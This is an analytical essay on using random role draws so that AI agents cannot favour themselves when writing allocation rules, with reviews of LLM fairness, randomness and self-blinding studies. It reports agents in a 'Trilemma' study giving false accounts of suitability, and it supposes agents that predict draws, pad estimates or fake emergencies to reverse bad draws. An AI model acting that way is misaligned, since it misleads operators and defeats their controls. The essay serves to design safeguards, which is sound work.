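Deck and colleagues told their AI agents to behave like college students. The agents took turns speaking, and the prompt kept a running bank balance for each. The main version of the experiment used three Gemini 2.5 models. For comparison, the researchers repeated it with three models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek, ChatGLM and Qwen) and three from American ones (an open OpenAI model and two Grok models).

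| Principle the group agreed on | Students | Gemini models | Chinese models | Other American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total groups | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The guaranteed minimum was the most popular choice everywhere. In the main comparison, 29 of 33 agent groups chose it, compared with 23 of 34 student groups. With so few groups, the difference could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.08).

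The differences between model families are larger. Maximin won in 14 of the 33 groups built on Chinese models, but in none of the Gemini groups. The language of the prompt also mattered. In English, 30 of 34 groups agreed on the guaranteed minimum and 4 failed to agree on anything. In Mandarin, 27 groups agreed on it and 6 reached no agreement, and in Spanish, 17 agreed on it and 15 reached no agreement. An operator therefore cannot assume that the result for one model in one language shows how AI agents in general choose when they don't know their role.

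Two groups could also agree on a guaranteed minimum and still want very different allocations because, as in the 12-unit game, the result depends on how high the minimum is.

Deck and colleagues' agents may also have been playing a part. They were imitating students in an experiment that researchers have cited for decades, and Cook and colleagues found that models often recognise such experiments. The agents' payoffs were only numbers in a prompt. No group of students or agents knew its income class before choosing, so neither version of the experiment shows how much the uncertainty changed anyone's choice.

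### A survey that matches the 12-unit game

In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models to choose between societies. They told each model that it would be randomly assigned the high or the low income in the society it chose.

The four societies are divisions from the 12-unit game, with each unit worth $10,000, though the poster does not mention this. From society A to society D, the high earner loses two dollars for every dollar the low earner gains. The last column shows how much constant relative risk aversion, measured by g as before, a selfish agent would need to choose each society at equal odds.

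| Society | High and low income | Same division in the 12-unit game | Average income | A selfish agent chooses it if g is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 and $10,000 | (10, 1) | $55,000 | below about 0.5 |
| B | $60,000 and $30,000 | (6, 3) | $45,000 | about 0.5 to 1.3 |
| C | $50,000 and $35,000 | (5, 3.5) | $42,500 | about 1.3 to 3.9 |
| D | $40,000 each | (4, 4) | $40,000 | above about 3.9 |

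All four models avoided society A, which a risk-neutral selfish agent would choose. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 favoured B or C. Phi 4 always chose D. A selfish agent would do this only if it were extremely cautious, but a mild dislike of inequality would lead to the same choice.

The rest of the survey suggests that income had little influence on the models' choices. In the second part, each society had low, moderate or high social mobility, meaning the chance of moving from the low income to the high one. Mobility makes no difference in society D, where both incomes are the same. Yet of the 190 answers that chose D, 145 picked the version with high mobility, 45 the version with moderate mobility and none the version with low mobility. The words "high mobility" themselves seem to have influenced the answers.

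In the third part, Dong and colleagues told the models their starting position and asked whether they would move to another society. Models that started with society A's high income of $100,000, the best position in the survey, gave it up in 92 of 100 answers, mostly for society C, where the high income was $50,000. Society C also had higher mobility in this version, which may explain some of the moves, but a selfish agent would be unlikely to give up that much income. A role lottery could not reduce self-favouring here, because the models were not favouring themselves.

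### The missing test

None of the studies reviewed here tests the complete design on an AI agent. In some, the model is told its role, and in others it chooses before a draw, but none shows the same agent changing its division because a real draw will decide which share it gets. The payoffs are also symbolic, and no study first established that the models would pursue them.

A direct test could use the 12-unit game, with units of computing time that the agent needs for its own task. The operator scores the agent only on that task, and the other party has a separate task. Before the main test, the operator checks that more units improve the agent's result and that the agent takes extra units when nobody else needs them.

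The same model then writes an allocation rule under three arrangements, each in a fresh session:

1. **Known role.** The agent knows its role. It plays role 1 in some sessions and role 2 in others.
2. **Role lottery.** The agent commits to a rule, and a real draw with equal odds then assigns the two roles.
3. **Role lottery with an empty role.** The agent faces the same draw, but nobody receives the other share, as in Hörisch's experiment with people.

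The table shows what four kinds of agent would do. The third is risk-neutral and subtracts 0.3 units from its payoff for every unit of difference between the two parties.

| Agent | Known role 1 | Known role 2 | Role lottery | Empty role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish and risk-neutral | (12, 0) | (0, 6) | (12, 0) | (12, 0) |
| Selfish and cautious (g = 1) | (12, 0) | (0, 6) | (6, 3) | (6, 3) |
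| Mildly averse to inequality | (12, 0) | (0, 6) | (4, 4) | (12, 0) |
| Always divides equally | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

The lottery works if an agent favours its own role when it knows which one it holds, but writes a single rule when it does not know, and keeps to that rule when the operator swaps the role labels. The two selfish agents and the inequality-averse one fit this pattern, although their divisions are very different. The agent that always divides equally does not fit it, because it has no bias for the lottery to remove.

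It is essential to test the agent in role 2, because the selfish, risk-neutral agent writes (12, 0) both in role 1 and under the lottery. An operator who tested only role 1 would conclude that the lottery had no effect.

Leaving the other role empty again distinguishes insurance from concern for the other party. Of the four agents, only the inequality-averse one changes its rule when nobody holds that role.

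A change in the rule could still come from the wording. The word "lottery" may remind a model of fairness, or the missing name may remove a habit of favouring itself. To separate these explanations from a response to the payoff, the operator can keep the wording and change the odds. Suppose the agent has a probability p of getting role 1. The cautious agent in the table maximises

p × ln(12 − t) + (1 − p) × ln(t/2)

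and the best choice is t = 12(1 − p). At equal odds, this gives (6, 3). If the agent has a 90% chance of role 1, it commits to (10.8, 0.6), and if it has a 10% chance, it commits to (1.2, 5.4). The other two agents that favour themselves would also change their rule at one of these extremes. A model that is only reacting to the idea of a lottery, or to the absence of its name, has no reason to change its rule with the odds.

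The operator should also check that the agent understands the game by asking what it would receive under a few sample rules. Deck and colleagues left out the comprehension test that the students had taken, and Phi 4's remarks about acceptance show that a model can mistake the game for a different one and still give an answer that looks sensible. Presenting the allocation test as ordinary scheduling work would make it harder for the agent to recognise as a test, and each version again needs several wordings.

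An agent may favour its own role when it knows which one it has. If the rule it fixes before the draw also favours the role it is later assigned, the draw has not hidden the role well enough. The agent may have found a clue in the task descriptions or in how the operator set up the draw.

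## What happens when the agent can guess its role

If an agent writes one rule that favours the role it later draws, this doesn't show that it guessed the role, because with two roles this happens half the time by chance. Over 100 fair draws, an agent that always writes unequal rules should get the larger share about 50 times, and has only a 2% chance of getting it more than 60 times. An operator who counts 70 can conclude that the agent either predicted the draws or found a way around them. The operator doesn't need a neutral reference allocation to run this test.

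### How a guess changes the rule

Let p be the agent's own estimate of its chance of getting role 1. Before the draw, its expected utility is

p × u(x₁) + (1 − p) × u(x₂)

At any p other than ½, an hour in the likelier role counts for more.

Suppose the agent divides 100 hours, none of which are lost in the transfer, and has constant relative risk aversion g, as defined earlier. Moving a little time from role 2 to role 1 adds p × x₁^(−g) to its expected utility for each hour moved and takes away (1 − p) × x₂^(−g). The two effects cancel out when

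x₁ / x₂ = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/g)

An agent with logarithmic utility has g = 1, so the ratio of the shares equals the odds, and role 1 gets the fraction p. The table gives the hours in role 1 for other attitudes to risk.

| g | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | Any split | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 69 | 90 | 99 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
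| 2 | 50 | 55 | 63 | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 53 | 57 | 63 |

A weak clue about its role changes a cautious agent's allocation only slightly, but a risk-neutral agent gives everything to role 1 once p, the probability that it will be assigned role 1, exceeds one half. For the risk-neutral agent, a 51% guess therefore has the same effect as certainty.

If the guess is accurate, a logarithmic agent expects p² + (1 − p)² of the total, which is 52 of the 100 hours at p = 0.6 and 82 at p = 0.9. A risk-neutral agent expects 60 and 90. If the guess is mistaken and the odds are even, the agent expects 50 hours whatever rule it writes. The rule is just as unequal, though, and one party still gets the smaller share.

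Weak clues that agree can also make the agent more confident. If three independent clues are each right 60% of the time and all point to role 1, they raise the odds of role 1 to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which makes p about 0.77. With more roles, a smaller lead is enough. A risk-neutral agent that assigns an 11% chance to one of ten roles and slightly under 10% to each of the others allocates everything to that one role.

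The 12-unit game behaves differently because half of each transferred unit is lost. A risk-neutral agent expects

p × (12 − t) + (1 − p) × t/2 = 12p + t × (1 − 3p)/2

The last term is negative whenever p is above one third, so the agent keeps t at zero and commits to (12, 0). It switches to (0, 6) only when its chance of role 1 falls below one third. An agent that is 60% sure of getting role 2 therefore writes the same rule as an agent with no clue at all. If a fraction k of each unit survives the transfer, the agent switches at p = k/(1 + k), which is one half when nothing is lost and one fifth when three quarters is lost. When transfers lose more, a small leak about the agent's role is therefore less likely to change its rule.

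They do this only for agents close to risk-neutral. An agent with logarithmic utility responds to any change in the odds, so when its chance of role 1 drops from 50% to 40%, it changes its allocation from (6, 3) to (4.8, 3.6).

### Draws that someone can predict

An agent can guess its role most easily if it can predict the draw. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (2026) gives the example of a lottery administrator who can predict the winning numbers. It argues that outsiders need to be able to prove that a high-stakes draw was fair.

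A language model asked to pick a party at random may choose predictably. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of choice by asking three Gemini models to guard four servers. Each model had to inspect one server per request and choose each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. An attacker who knew how often a model inspected each server would succeed 75% of the time if the model chose evenly. The models understood that they should choose evenly, but over 1,024 separate requests per model, each hardly ever inspected one of the servers. Such an attacker would therefore succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

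Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for samples from 15 probability distributions. When each sample came from a separate request, ten models failed the statistical test on all 15. For a weighted coin that should come up 1 in 70% of tosses, five models had the same error, 0.32, which is about what a model would get by answering 1 every time. When six models had to place the correct answers to multiple-choice questions evenly among four positions, one model put 54.6% of them in position C and 4.5% in position A.

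Fair results in one setting are weak evidence of fairness in another. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), several models' coin tosses were nearly fair in one language but heavily skewed in another. Asked for a whole number from −10 to 10, most models favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative. They did much better with four-digit PINs, which have ten thousand options, but a role lottery usually has only a few.

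An agent could exploit such habits without breaking into anything. If a copy of the same model makes the draw, the agent probably has the same favourites and can predict the result by considering what it would pick itself.

In Gu and colleagues' tests, changing the sampling settings did not fix the problem, but supplying random numbers from outside did. Strong models could convert those numbers into the distribution they needed, although they made mistakes when the conversion was complicated. In the competitive games of *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models used random numbers the system supplied when the prompt hinted that they should, while weaker ones mostly kept playing predictably. It is safer to have ordinary software do the conversion as well, which takes one line of code.

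The order of a list can also make the result predictable. When Gu and colleagues asked a model for a random pick from "left, right, up, down, fire", it favoured "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it favoured "left" and "right". Ordinary software has a cruder version of this fault if it gives role 1 to the first agent to register. An agent can then work out its role if it knows the registration order, or secure role 1 if it can register first.

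### What repeated rounds teach

An agent that divides resources every day can learn from past draws. If a faulty device gives it role 1 in 60% of rounds, it needs about 100 rounds to clearly distinguish the bias from chance. It may act on the pattern much sooner, because a risk-neutral agent only needs to think one role is slightly more likely than the other.

Trying to give each party role 1 equally often can make the assignments easier to guess than a faulty device would. If two parties take turns holding role 1, both know every assignment in advance. If an operator instead shuffles four rounds so that each party gets role 1 exactly twice, the odds are even before the first round, but anyone who has kept count knows the last assignment before it is made. There is also a one-in-three chance that the first two rounds reveal the third. Each round needs an independent draw, even though one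 party will sometimes lose four times in a row.

Language models tend to even out their draws when their earlier draws are in context. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits with all its previous draws in its context. The totals were reasonably even, but the model avoided digits it had recently used. With only the last draw in context, the sequence followed a strong pattern that reversed direction at each step. If a model runs the lottery with a memory of past rounds, the totals can therefore look fair even though each result helps an observer guess the next.

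### Roles that reveal who will hold them

Even a perfect random device can't make a role uncertain if only one party can do its work. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a simulated company in which AI agents staff two projects on behalf of four employees. One project needs a data scientist and a backend engineer, and the other needs a data scientist and a product manager. Bob is the only backend engineer and Dan the only product manager, so their assignments are certain before any draw. A lottery could decide only which project each of the two data scientists, Alice and Carol, joins. If Bob's agent wrote the rule for all four positions, its p for the engineer's role would be 1.

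An agent that writes the role descriptions can deliberately make its own role easy to guess. For example, it can require that the job assigned to role 1 already have the training data loaded, when only its own job does. The requirement may be reasonable, and the operator may be unable to tell whether it is.

The experiment gives some reason for suspicion. Each data scientist's agent could read private messages showing that its employee wanted to avoid Bob, who had harassed her. The system prompt told the agents to keep private matters private, but another agent kept asking them for concrete reasons. Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those either made false claims about fit or scheduling or presented a true consideration as if it were their actual reason. Alice's agent claimed a project for her even though it could read that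 she was unprepared for it. No one had instructed the agents to mislead anybody, although Taraz and colleagues deliberately closed off the easy ways out, including handing the decision to someone else. The agents also had a sympathetic motive, but an operator relying on one of them to say who was suited to which role would still have received a false account.

Bob's position illustrates a second gap, because he is outside any draw between Alice and Carol. Suppose an agent divides 120 hours among three roles. It will draw role 1 or role 2 against another party, while a third party always holds role 3. Let w be how much the agent cares about the third party's utility compared with its own. With logarithmic utility, the agent maximises

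½ ln(x₁) + ½ ln(x₂) + w × ln(x₃)

The agent gives role 3 the fraction w/(1 + w) of the hours and splits the rest equally between the other two roles. At w = ½, all three roles get 40 hours. At w = 1, role 3 gets 60 and the others get 30 each. A risk-neutral agent gives role 3 all the hours if w is above ½ and none if it is below.

The holder of role 3 might be the agent's client or another copy of the same model. The agent would then have steered most of the hours to a party it favours, even though the draw between roles 1 and 2 was fair. If the agent instead cares nothing for the third party, w is zero and role 3 gets nothing, because the lottery gives the agent no reason to protect a role it can't draw. Everyone whose share depends on the rule therefore has to be in the draw, or someone else has to fix the outsiders' shares before the agent divides the rest.

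### When an unlucky draw does not count

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied what people do when they run the draw themselves. In the experiments reported in *In a very different voice* (1997), each participant had to divide two tasks, one with positive consequences and one dull, between herself and another participant. When the instructions did not mention morality, 16 of 20 women took the better task, though only one later said this was the moral thing to do.

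In the next study, the experimenters suggested tossing a coin. Ten of 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin would give the better task to nine or more of ten participants about 1% of the time. In a third study, participants could accept an assignment made by the experimenter, and they did so significantly more often when it gave them the better task.

These samples were tiny, but larger experiments found a weaker version of the same effect. In *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019) gave online participants a choice between a five-minute and a twenty-minute arithmetic task. In the two studies where people used their own coins, 69 of 101 and 168 of 242 reported that they got the shorter task. If everyone tossed a coin and all the winners were honest, between 37% and 39% of the losers took the shorter task anyway.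 So most losers probably accepted the result, which one would not have expected from Batson's ten coin-tossers.

Batson, Thompson and Chen, in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether people cheated because they had lost sight of the relevant social standard, and found no support for this explanation. Another paper with the same main title, *Moral hypocrisy* (2014), reports that people were willing to let a coin decide payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This suggests some of them had fudging in mind from the start. Others may have tossed the coin hoping to win honestly and looked for an excuse only after they lost.

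For a role lottery, an escape that the agent plans matters most, because it changes the rule as well as the assignment. Suppose the draw is fair, but whenever the agent gets the smaller share, it has a probability r of reversing the result, by persuasion or by reporting the draw falsely. If role 1 has the larger share, its expected utility is

½u(x₁) + ½ × [r × u(x₁) + (1 − r) × u(x₂)]

An agent that expects to reverse a fraction r of its losses is in the same position as one with a probability p = (1 + r)/2 of getting role 1. If it expects to reverse 20% of its losses, it writes the rule it would write with a 60% chance of getting role 1. If it reversed losses as often as the online participants apparently did, p would be about 0.68 or 0.69. If it can always discard one bad draw and try again, p is 0.75.

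So a chance to reopen the division has the same effect as a leak, even if the agent has no clue about the draw. The operator has to remove that chance before the agent writes the rule, because closing it later comes too late to change the rule. (A trade after the draw that both parties want is different, since the other party can refuse it.)

### How constitutions keep lawmakers uncertain

Vermeule's essay on veil rules examines how constitutional law can make it hard for legislators to work out who will gain from a decision.

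One technique is to make laws general and forward-looking. The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, by which a legislature punishes particular people without a trial, and ex post facto laws, which punish acts that were lawful at the time. Lawmakers who have to write rules for the future conduct of unnamed people are less sure that only their opponents will suffer. An agent is under the same restriction if it has to write "jobs that need over 60 hours go first" rather than "job A goes first".

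Another technique is to delay when the rule takes effect. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a raise can't be sure they will still be in office to receive it. This creates little uncertainty, because in many elections well over 90% of the House members who seek re-election win. In the two-role problem, an agent with logarithmic utility still allocates 90% to the likelier role when p = 0.9.

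People who write a durable rule are uncertain how it will affect them, because they may change places while it lasts. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave this idea its best-known form in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They argue that self-interested people can agree on a fair constitution because it governs a long series of later decisions, and no one can predict whether she will win or lose each one. Each person therefore has an interest in choosing rules that work tolerably well from any position, much as card players can agree on the rules before anyone has seen a hand. Buchanan later called this condition the "veil of uncertainty".

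Unlike Rawls's chooser, the people behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil know their names, talents and present interests, and are ignorant only of the future. Buchanan and Tullock accepted that their analysis has little relevance to a society where class, race or religion divides people so sharply that they can predict the coalitions, and where one coalition is already stronger when they write the constitution.

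AI agents can easily be divided in this way. If one agent always runs long training jobs and another always runs short searches, "long jobs go first" favours the first agent as surely as a rule that named it, and because the rule is durable, the advantage lasts. A general rule helps only when each party's jobs vary enough that the rule could favour or disfavour it. Unlike every other technique here, an actual random draw doesn't need that variety, but each party must be able to hold each role.

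Vermeule emphasises two drawbacks of veil rules. They withhold useful information, because the facts that would let a decision-maker favour herself are often ones she needs to decide well. They also reduce motivation, since people work less hard on decisions when they can't see what they stand to gain.

The first drawback is the more serious one when the operator chose the agent for its knowledge of the jobs. If the operator hides which job is whose by removing details of the data, deadlines and tools, the agent may no longer be able to tell that one job needs 60 hours and the other needs only 20. The second drawback is smaller under a real lottery, because the agent will hold one of the roles and so still has a reason to make both good.

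### Telling an agent to ignore what it knows

An operator who discovers that the agent has learned its role could ask it to write the rule as if it had not. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B could do this with other kinds of information, such as a person's gender or race. They wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, with a version of each for every combination of two genders and four races. They also wrote a version that mentioned neither, to see how the model decides when it does not know them.

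The table shows how far each model's answers were, on average, from its truly blind answers. The unit is the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 1.34 would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into a 79% chance.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
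| Use a redacted version of the case and forget the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and directly asking the model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce the average tilt towards particular groups, but partly by shifting individual answers, sometimes past the blind answer. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by default and disfavoured them when told to answer as if it did not know.

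Both models did much better when they could consult a fresh copy of themselves that had never received the information. They mostly adopted the copy's answer, which brought their answers closer to the blind ones than any instruction had. Their remaining bias for or against any group was no longer significant.

Christian and Mazor's second experiment is closer to the case of an agent dividing resources, because it involves two parties with opposed interests. They wrote 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, and presented each side in turn as the user's own. Both models strongly favoured the user. Instructions made little difference to Qwen, but GPT-4.1 overcorrected when told not to be sycophantic, siding significantly against the user.

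Here, too, a blind copy helped, but only partly. The copy saw the two sides under random letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q". After reading the copy's unbiased verdict, GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it did not. For Qwen, the rates were 94% and 89%. Batson's participants similarly accepted an assignment more readily when it suited them.

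If these results carry over to allocation, an operator whose agent has learned its role should have a fresh copy write the rule, and make that rule binding without asking the original to approve it. The copy has to know the stakes and the odds, because its reason to write a balanced rule is that the agent could get either role.

The operator should also write the copy's instructions itself. Christian and Mazor let the models decide when to consult a copy and what to tell it. Neither model consulted one in more than 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. When told to ignore the information, Qwen revealed the person's gender through pronouns in 78% of its requests. A description of a job may also reveal its owner, through a file name or a familiar deadline.

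Both models are old, and newer ones may be better at ignoring information. The experiments also covered only race, gender and the user's side of a dispute, so they don't show how well a model can ignore a role in which it has its own stake.

### What a trustworthy draw needs

The random result must come from outside the agent and any copy of it. A hardware device or an ordinary software generator will do if neither party can influence it or see its output early. The agent also has to believe the odds are even. If it suspects the operator of rigging the draw against it, its p is not one half, and it will write a skewed rule even if the lottery is fair.

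The parties can avoid having to trust one another by making the draw together:

1. The agent submits its allocation rule and the role descriptions. The operator records them with the time and sends the other party a copy.
2. The agent, the other party and the operator each choose a long secret number and publish its hash. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the number, but from which it is practically impossible to recover the number.
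3. All three reveal their numbers, and everyone checks them against the hashes.
4. They add the numbers. If the total is even, the agent gets role 1, and if it is odd, it gets role 2.

The total is equally likely to be odd or even as long as at least one participant chose odd or even at random and kept the number secret, so it does not matter if the agent picks a favourite number. The hashes stop anyone from changing a number after seeing the others. A participant who has seen the other numbers could still refuse to reveal its own if the total would be unfavourable, so the operator has to announce beforehand that a participant who refuses gets the smaller share.

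The recorded rule needs to cover everything the agent might later use to alter the division, including overhead charges, exceptions and who interprets the rule. After the draw, software should apply the shares without asking the agent. If an emergency makes a change unavoidable, someone with no stake in either role should decide on it. Otherwise, the agent can plan to declare an emergency whenever it draws the worse role.

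Someone other than the agent also has to check the role descriptions before the draw. The other party is well placed to do this because it knows whether it could carry out each role and would suffer if assigned one it couldn't. But it may object to reasonable requirements for selfish reasons, so the operator should ask for evidence, such as a short trial of each job in each role.

The operator can test for leaks by showing a fresh copy of the model everything the agent could see before committing to its rule, then asking which role the agent will get. Over 400 draws, random guesses will be 45% to 55% correct about 95% of the time. A higher score means that something reveals the roles, and the operator can remove one detail at a time to find it. A score near 50% is weaker evidence that the roles are hidden, since the agent may remember earlier rounds that the copy has never seen.

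Sometimes the agent can't divide the hours well without the details that identify the jobs. If both parties could still fill either role, the operator can let the other party choose first, because this doesn't depend on the agent not knowing which job is which. However, an agent that knows the other party's preferences can exploit them. If only one party can fill each role, a draw or a choice can't change who gets which role, so someone other than the agent has to set the shares.

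## What a random draw costs when roles are not interchangeable

Two agents may both be able to fill either role, but each may be better at one than the other. Suppose agent A's work is worth 10 points to the operator when it codes and 4 when it reviews, while agent B's is worth 5 when it codes and 7 when it reviews.

| Assignment | A's work | B's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A codes, B reviews | 10 | 7 | 17 |
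| A reviews, B codes | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Fair draw, on average | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The operator loses 4 of the 17 points on average, or about 24%, by drawing lots. This is the assignment loss, the value an operator loses by assigning roles at random instead of to the agents best suited to them.

The loss from a random draw depends on how much better each agent is in one role than in the other. A produces 6 points more as a coder than as a reviewer, and B produces 2 points less as a coder than as a reviewer. Correcting a bad draw therefore adds 8 points, and a fair draw is bad half the time. If B produced 7 points as a coder and 1 as a reviewer, A would be better at both jobs, but a random draw would lose nothing because either assignment would total 11 points.

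### How the loss grows with the number of agents

Suppose there are n agents and n roles, and each agent's value in each role is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. A random draw produces an average value of one half per agent, for any n. As n grows, there are more possible assignments, so the average value per agent under the best one approaches one.

*The ζ(2) Limit in the Random Assignment Problem* (Aldous, 2000) proves that as the number of agents, n, grows, the lowest possible sum of their shortfalls from 1 tends to π²/6, or about 1.645. The best average is therefore about 1 − 1.645/n for large n.

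| Number of agents | Average under a draw | Average under the best assignment | Assignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.84 to 0.91 | 41% to 45% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 49% |
| No limit | 0.5 | Approaches 1 | Approaches 50% |

(For ten agents, the lower figure uses the formula 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem* established for exponentially distributed shortfalls and which overstates uniform ones. The upper figure is what agents would average if each could have its own best role.)

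Aldous also proved that when a large group of agents is assigned to roles optimally, half get the role they are best at, a quarter get their second best and an eighth get their third best. When 100 agents draw roles at random, on average one agent gets its best role.

With uniform values, the loss cannot exceed one half because no value can exceed 1. If values instead follow an exponential distribution, a few agents are exceptionally good at a few roles. With 100 agents, the average value under the best assignment is between 4.2 and 5.2 times the average under a random draw, so the draw loses 76% to 81% of the best average. *On the maximum of random assignment process* (2022) derives how the best total grows for several standard distributions.

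These figures are based on the assumption that an agent's skill in one role is unrelated to its skill in another. This is unlikely to be true of real models, since a model that codes well probably reviews well too. If the skill gap between any two agents were the same in every role, the loss would be zero.

### How much role assignment matters for language models

*Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared random assignment with assignment by ability on 448 graduate-level science questions. In one debate format, a model argued for an answer, another argued against it and a third judged. Three random assignments of Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large scored between 50.7% and 55.6%, while assignment by ability scored 59.2%. In a second format, where each role used a different method of reasoning, random assignments scored between 53.6%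 and 60.3%, while assignment by ability scored 66.3%. In relative terms, assignment by ability scored about 11% higher than the average random assignment in the first format and 13% higher in the second.

Assignment loss accounts for only part of that gap. Zhang and colleagues chose a model for each role anew on every question and could give one model several roles, so they could leave out a weak model, whereas a role lottery has to place everyone. The models also scored all the trial answers, including their own, to decide which model best suited each role, so a model could have given itself a high score to get a particular role.

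The differences were smaller in *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which one model plans a task, a second executes it and a third verifies the result. Kim and colleagues tried all 27 ways of filling the three roles with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Teams with the Anthropic model as executor had a pass rate about 3 percentage points higher than the others, and the choice of planner made no clear difference. A lottery among the three models would make a different model the executor two times out of three, which would lower the pass rate by about 2 points on average compared with always using the Anthropic model in that role.

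The ranking of the 27 teams also changed a great deal when the researchers repeated the runs, with correlations of only 0.09 to 0.28. An operator who picks the best team from a single test may be picking a lucky one, and would then overestimate how much worse a random draw does. Repeating the test is worthwhile before giving up any of the lottery's protection to avoid that loss.

### Drawing for the shares alone

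An operator can assign the tasks by ability, so that A codes and B reviews, and use the draw only for the shares. The agent that writes the rule commits to two shares before the draw decides who gets which. The work is then worth 17 points every time, and while writing the rule the agent still doesn't know which share it will get.

A random draw works when the share is a reward that either party can use equally well, such as credit or computing time for a later project. It fails when the share is what an agent needs to do its task. Suppose coding needs 60 of 100 hours and reviewing needs 20. If the reviewer draws the larger share, the coder cannot finish. The operator therefore has to assign 60 hours to coding and 20 to reviewing, and draw only for the remaining 20.

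The agent now has a reason to exaggerate what its own task needs. If A claims 70 hours for coding, it gets 10 extra hours for certain, and the pool shrinks to 10, of which it expects 5. It therefore expects 15 spare hours instead of the 10 it would expect with an honest estimate, so each hour of padding gains it half an hour on average. The operator can return unused hours to the pool, but only if it can tell useful hours from wasted ones.

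An agent with an easy task also keeps that advantage. The operator could pay a fixed amount for the harder task outside the draw, but would have to decide how much the extra work deserves. That decision brings back part of the neutral reference allocation that the lottery was supposed to make unnecessary.

An operator who asks an agent to match tasks to abilities should state the objective exactly. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found that several leading models, when told to be fair, tended to favour a higher total benefit over equal benefits. The most effective way to steer a model towards a particular standard was to give it a mathematical objective without mentioning fairness. "Maximise the total value of the two tasks" is therefore a better instruction for this step than "assign the tasks fairly". The agent's estimates of ability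 still need an independent check, because Taraz and colleagues' agents gave false accounts of who was suited to which project.

### Drawing among equally qualified agents

When there are several agents of each kind, the operator can hold a separate draw for each kind. Suppose two projects each need a coder and a reviewer, and there are two agents like A and two like B. One draw decides which project each A-type agent codes for, and the other decides which project each B-type agent reviews. The total is 34 points, compared with an average of 26 if all four agents enter one draw.

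But an A-type agent now knows it will be a coder. If it divides 120 units of credit among the four roles and is selfish and risk-neutral, it gives everything to the coders and expects 60. In a single draw over all four roles, it would expect 30 under any rule. The draw within the group stops it from favouring one coder's role over the other, but it can still favour coders over reviewers. The operator can prevent this by setting the total for each group and letting the agent divide only its own group's total. The more specialised the agents are, the more of the division the operator has to decide.

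The operator can also limit each role's draw to agents whose work comes within a chosen margin, d points, of the best available for that role. If every role gets filled, the loss cannot exceed d points per role. A higher d allows a larger loss and leaves each agent less able to predict its role. As with the role descriptions, somebody other than the agent has to set the standard. When measured differences are as small and unstable as some of those on TeamBench, the operator can reasonably treat the models as equally qualified and let all of them into every draw.

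### Trading after the draw

Agents can undo a bad draw by swapping roles. Suppose each agent's score is the value of its work plus one point for each unit in its share, and the agents are risk-neutral. A writes a rule that divides 12 units between the coder and the reviewer. If the shares are equal and A draws the reviewer's role, swapping gives A 6 more points and the other agent, B, 2 more, so both agree to it. A therefore always ends up coding, and the assignment loss disappears.

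Since A can predict this, it can write a rule that favours the coder's role. But the coder's extra share must be worth less to B than the 2 points B gains by reviewing, or B will not give up the role.

| Shares (coder, reviewer) | Is trade allowed? | Who codes? | A's expected score | B's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | No | Whoever draws the role | 13 | 12 |
| (6, 6) | Yes | A | 16 | 13 |
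| Just short of (7, 5) | Yes | A | Just under 17 | Just over 12 |
| (8, 4) | Yes, but B refuses | Whoever draws the role | 13 | 12 |

A writes the rule, so it commits to one just short of (7, 5) and collects nearly all 4 points that trade recovers. B does only slightly better than it would under a draw without trade. If B wrote the rule, it could do the same by committing to nearly (3, 9), which would leave A with just over the 13 points it would expect from such a draw.

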